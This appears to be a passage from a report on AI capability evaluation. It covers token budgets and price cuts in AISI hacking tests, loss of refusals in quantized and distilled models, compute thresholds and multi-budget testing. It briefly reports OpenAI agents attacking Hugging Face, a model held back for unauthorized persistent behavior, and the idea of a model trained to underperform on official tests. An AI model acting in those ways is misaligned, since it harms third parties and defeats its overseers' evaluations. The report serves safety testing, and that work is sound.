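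The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to improve. AISI tracks progress by the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that, at 2.5 million tokens, the length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing sixfold in a year. If that trend were 60% steeper, the length would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year.

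The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the general pattern. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The estimate therefore exceeds what the tasks can measure, and mostly shows that the set has become too easy.

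AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its trend figures so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The low limit is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker can use more tokens.

### How a price cut changes a test result

In AISI's hacking tests, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. This makes it possible to estimate what falling prices do for an attacker. Suppose the attacker spends D dollars per attempt at a price of p dollars per million tokens. The money buys D/p million tokens, and:

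success rate = a + b × log₁₀(D/p)

Here b is the gain in percentage points from using ten times as many tokens. If the price falls by a factor of k and D stays the same, the success rate rises by b × log₁₀(k) percentage points. A tenfold price cut therefore adds b points, as would spending ten times as much at the old price.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which makes b about 18 points. The table follows an attacker who can afford at most 2 million tokens per attempt at the original price.

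| Price per token | Tokens the same money buys | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 million | 5% |
| 5 times cheaper | 10 million | 17% |
| 10 times cheaper | 20 million | 23% |
| 25 times cheaper | 50 million | 30% |

The model is the same in every row. A tester who had used 2 million tokens would have published the 5% figure, which would have become misleading even though no one had released anything new. Such changes can be sudden, as when OpenAI's July 2026 price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna let customers buy five times as many input tokens for the same money. But if tokens of constant quality get only 40% cheaper per year, as Zhu estimated, the attacker in the example gains just 4 points a year.

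The straight line can't continue forever, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. Each further step also takes ten times as many tokens as the last, so the gains soon become expensive again.

An attacker who can afford a large token budget for each attempt may still prefer a small one. If every attempt in AISI's illustration used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the small budget (twenty attempts of 2 million each) and 167 million at the large one. Cheaper tokens don't change which budget has the lowest cost per success, because they reduce the cost at every budget by the same proportion. But if each attempt also has a drawback unrelated to tokens, such as needing a new account or risking detection, cheaper tokens favor fewer, longer attempts.

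An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. At a rate of 5%, the model might solve any task once in twenty attempts, so that repeating short attempts eventually works. Or it might always solve one task in twenty and never the others, however many short attempts it makes. AISI's late successes suggest that at least some tasks need longer attempts. For those tasks, cheaper tokens make an attack possible for people who could not have paid for it before.

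### Tasks on which extra tokens don't help

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the same pattern holds outside hacking. At AISI, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts per task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, software told the model whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit above what evaluators usually set.

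| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

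On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens barely improved results, and every model had stopped improving within the usual token limit. Gains in programming were also small, but because evaluators already allow many tokens there. The first two gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues compared these results with earlier AISI data on hacking. All ten models tested on the narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably stuck, and Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

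According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can test an exploit by running it and use a failure to plan its next attempt, but a conversation with a patient gives no such signal. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised scores by 25 points when software marked their answers right or wrong, and by 9 points when it didn't.

A token limit is a serious weakness in a hacking test and probably a minor one in a test of persuasion, where a model can't easily find out whether a post convinced anybody. Tests in which the model learns whether its answer is correct can also overstate what it could do for an attacker on a real network, who can't always tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

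McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at both high and low budgets matter, because the former show what a well-funded group could do and the latter show what people with little money could do. As the price falls, abilities that required a high budget become available at a low one, so evaluators with results across the whole range can see which abilities will become affordable next.

### Testing time and release dates

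Efficiency can also leave less time for testing. In April 2025 OpenAI stated in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep its evaluations up to pace, it built a growing set of automated tests, which experts supplement with slower "deep dives". If a deep dive takes three weeks and a new version appears every two weeks, experts who test one version at a time can examine only two of every three, and the automated tests have to catch any problems in the third.

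The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Cheap models could weaken the testing of expensive ones in this way. If a capable open-weight model were released with poor safeguards, any closed developer could argue that its own caution no longer protects anyone.

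On August 18, 2026, however, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework. TechSpot reported that OpenAI was slowing both its development work and Astra's release. The company's September price list already included a model called gpt-6-astra. If this was the same model, the delay lasted only weeks.

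On September 28, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company would not release the model.

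OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because testers found a problem with the model's own behavior. This is good evidence that companies don't always release models as soon as they can. But a test of a model's own behavior may miss what a determined attacker could do with it. Astra was also a flagship, which a company has most reason to examine closely, so the decision shows little about how long testers get with a small, cheap model or a new version of an old one.

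Late safety tests are a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can still change the safeguards. Z.ai may have run its own tests before it released GLM-5.2, but AISI's results appeared only the following month, when anyone could already have downloaded the parameters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protection at three stages: research, internal use and release to customers. Once a model runs on other people's machines, its developer has little control over protection at the third stage.

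### Quantized copies

Many people who run a model on their own machine use a quantized copy, but the developer usually tested the original. Third parties often make these copies, sometimes with a single command, and check only whether the copies still give good answers.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether good answers reliably show that a quantized copy of a model is still safe. The study covered 45 quantized copies of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 8 points higher than the original on a measure of text quality, so a check of quality alone would have approved it.

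The results depended heavily on the quantization method. Seven of the nine copies were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular ways to reduce a model to 4 bits, although these methods produced only 11 of the 45 copies. Copies in the GGUF format, common on home computers, did much better as long as they kept at least 4 bits per parameter, with refusal rates changing by less than 3 points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reached a less alarming result with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Its 4-bit copy complied with 35%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognizing danger. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was less safe than the original, but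 only when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. It then went on to produce harmful content in 24% of cases, compared with 18% for the original, according to an AI judge. The third model showed no significant change.

Both studies included Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that its AWQ and GPTQ copies refused plain harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often, but Kaya found that a copy made by simple rounding resisted jailbreaks more often. Both results can hold because the methods and prompts differed, but together they rule out any general statement about how 4-bit quantization affects a model.

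Rounding changes every parameter slightly, so Kaya also tested whether any change of that size might disturb the refusals. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise of the same size had almost no effect on average, whereas reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behavior. The effect on a model's refusals therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which can't be determined from the number of bits. Kaya concludes that testers have to compare every copy with its original.

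Earlier research was just as divided. Kaya cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized variants that found no method consistently the safest. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews work from 2024 and 2025 and finds mixed results for models quantized after training, while methods that continue training during quantization tended to weaken safety. It also cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently across methods. If that holds, the losses in Kadadekar's small models may overstate the problem for the much larger open-weight models that can carry out cyberattacks.

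These losses matter less to a skilled attacker than their size would suggest, because someone who can remove a model's safety training directly doesn't need rounding errors to weaken it. Weakened refusals mainly help people who download a ready-made copy and wouldn't know how to alter it. They are also a problem for companies that offer a small model to the public believing it behaves like the original.

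### Distilled models

Distillation changes a model much more than rounding does, because the smaller model goes through new training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each to imitate a larger model from the same family on about 15,000 harmless instructions, once with plain text and once with a chat template, the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The table shows the share of harmful requests each small model complied with, on the benchmark where the chat template weakened its refusals most.

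| Small model | Before | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18% | 18% | 31% |

Nothing in the training data was harmful, so a developer could cause this damage without noticing. The chat template also made the models more useful, which gives developers a reason to choose the riskier method.

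Distillation may not be the main cause, however. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the small models on the same instructions without a larger model to imitate. With the chat template, Gemma then complied with 53% of harmful requests and Qwen with 32%, about as many as after distillation. Only Llama did clearly better without the larger model, at 23%. Much of the loss in safety therefore seems to come from further training of any kind. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the template used with the small model, but this explanation doesn't fit all their results. In a separate test with Llama and Gemma, compliance stayed close to its original level whenever the large and small models used different templates.

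*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also reports that simple distillation of reasoning ability systematically weakened safety, whether or not the resulting model reasoned before answering. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer through distillation that made them less safe. One suggested reason is that distillation amplifies small flaws in the larger model. That model, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave in to only 3.1% of the jailbreaks, but the models trained on its responses failed noticeably more often.

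*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), however, found that distilled models protected private information better than ordinary ones. In one type of attack, the leak rate fell from 97% to 50%. But the rate of stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts rose from 5% to 10.5%. A single safety score would hide these opposite changes, so testing only refusals isn't enough for a distilled model.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss cheap inference

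The EU's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to identify models that deserve close attention. It treats a model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation a model's training took even before testing it. It also covers the largest models, where dangerous abilities usually appear first.

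The threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts training but not inference. At an estimated two operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for a run of 100 million tokens, so about 700,000 such runs would use 10²⁵ operations. A model just below the threshold stays below it however long it runs, although AISI found that attacks that fail in shorter runs can succeed in longer ones.

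Better training methods also bring models below the threshold without making them less dangerous. If developers learn to train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the computation, one that used to need 3 × 10²⁵ operations needs only 3 × 10²⁴. Puri notes that all the small models in the RAND simulation of fraud and propaganda campaigns fell below the EU threshold and ran on chips that American export controls did not restrict.

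Lowering the limits on computation would not solve this, because any limit low enough to stop the simulated campaigns would also block ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured the computation needed for five such uses: recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each needed more than any of the simulated campaigns. A single biomedical experiment used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of false content.

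Defenders of compute limits reply that the limits at least keep harmful campaigns small. Puri agrees for threats that grow with computation, such as mass surveillance or swarms of drones. But the Brexit botnet was too small for such a limit to affect.

Puri proposes instead to judge models by what they can do. OpenAI uses both approaches: its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal duties and depends on compute thresholds, while its own Preparedness Framework does not use them. Capability tests have weaknesses too. They require expertise and become outdated quickly, and Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests. A low token limit would make this easier, because the developer would only have to make the model work too slowly to finish within the limit.

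A reasonable compromise is to keep the threshold as a trigger for testing and add a second trigger for smaller models that score as well on a hacking test as a model that is already restricted. The threshold would cover new abilities when they first appear, and the second trigger would cover them as they spread to smaller, cheaper models.

### Testing at several budgets

AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both recommend that evaluators publish a capability curve, which gives the success rate at every budget up to the limit. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by the growth at the limit:

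growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as weak. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. Dividing the 3-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives growth of about 10 points, so the testers stopped too early. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets beyond which extra tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. Its hacking tests haven't reached that point with most current models.

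Governments and big companies can afford larger tests. Running AISI's set of 71 narrow hacking tasks five times each takes 355 runs, which would cost $3,550 per model at an average of $10 per run. Ten runs of The Last Ones at Opus 4.6's price add $850. The total becomes a serious expense only when the same evaluators have to test many models, all their new versions and dozens of compressed copies. Smaller laboratories and academic researchers would struggle with the cost sooner.

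Cheaper tokens also help evaluators, provided they use more of them. When prices fall, a test with a fixed token limit stays the same size, while an attacker can buy more tokens every month with the same money. If evaluators set the limit in dollars, their tests would grow at the same rate as the attacks. They could still report the score at 2.5 million tokens for comparison with older models, since a capability curve includes the scores at both limits.

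Testers can get early warning of what attackers will be able to do by paying for more tokens than attackers can afford today. Testing with ten times as many tokens shows roughly what attackers will be able to afford after a tenfold fall in cost. If the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year, as Denain estimates, testers get 12 to 17 months' warning. If only the token price falls, at Zhu's rate of 40% per year, they get four and a half years. They get no such warning of abilities that arrive with a new model.

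Cheaper testing methods are still at an early stage. AISI hopes to predict results at high token budgets from shorter runs, but considers this an open problem. The predictions would have to cover tasks on which a model fails completely until it has used tens of millions of tokens. For quantized copies, Kadadekar built a quick screen that checks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case for full testing, and cleared 23 of the 45 copies. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on these same copies, and it would need retuning for other models.

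Retesting matters most when a model changes without getting a new name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of AISI's simulated networks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluators to record exactly which version they tested and to fix the number of attempts in advance. A large price cut should also prompt evaluators to repeat a test, or at least to recheck the upper part of the curve. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and money, but not all do. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether a reassuring score reflects a weak model or a small budget.

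Copies of an open-weight model will still be in circulation when the tokens for a much longer attack cost a tenth as much. The developer can act on test results only before release, so its testers need to use the token budget that attackers will have in a few years.
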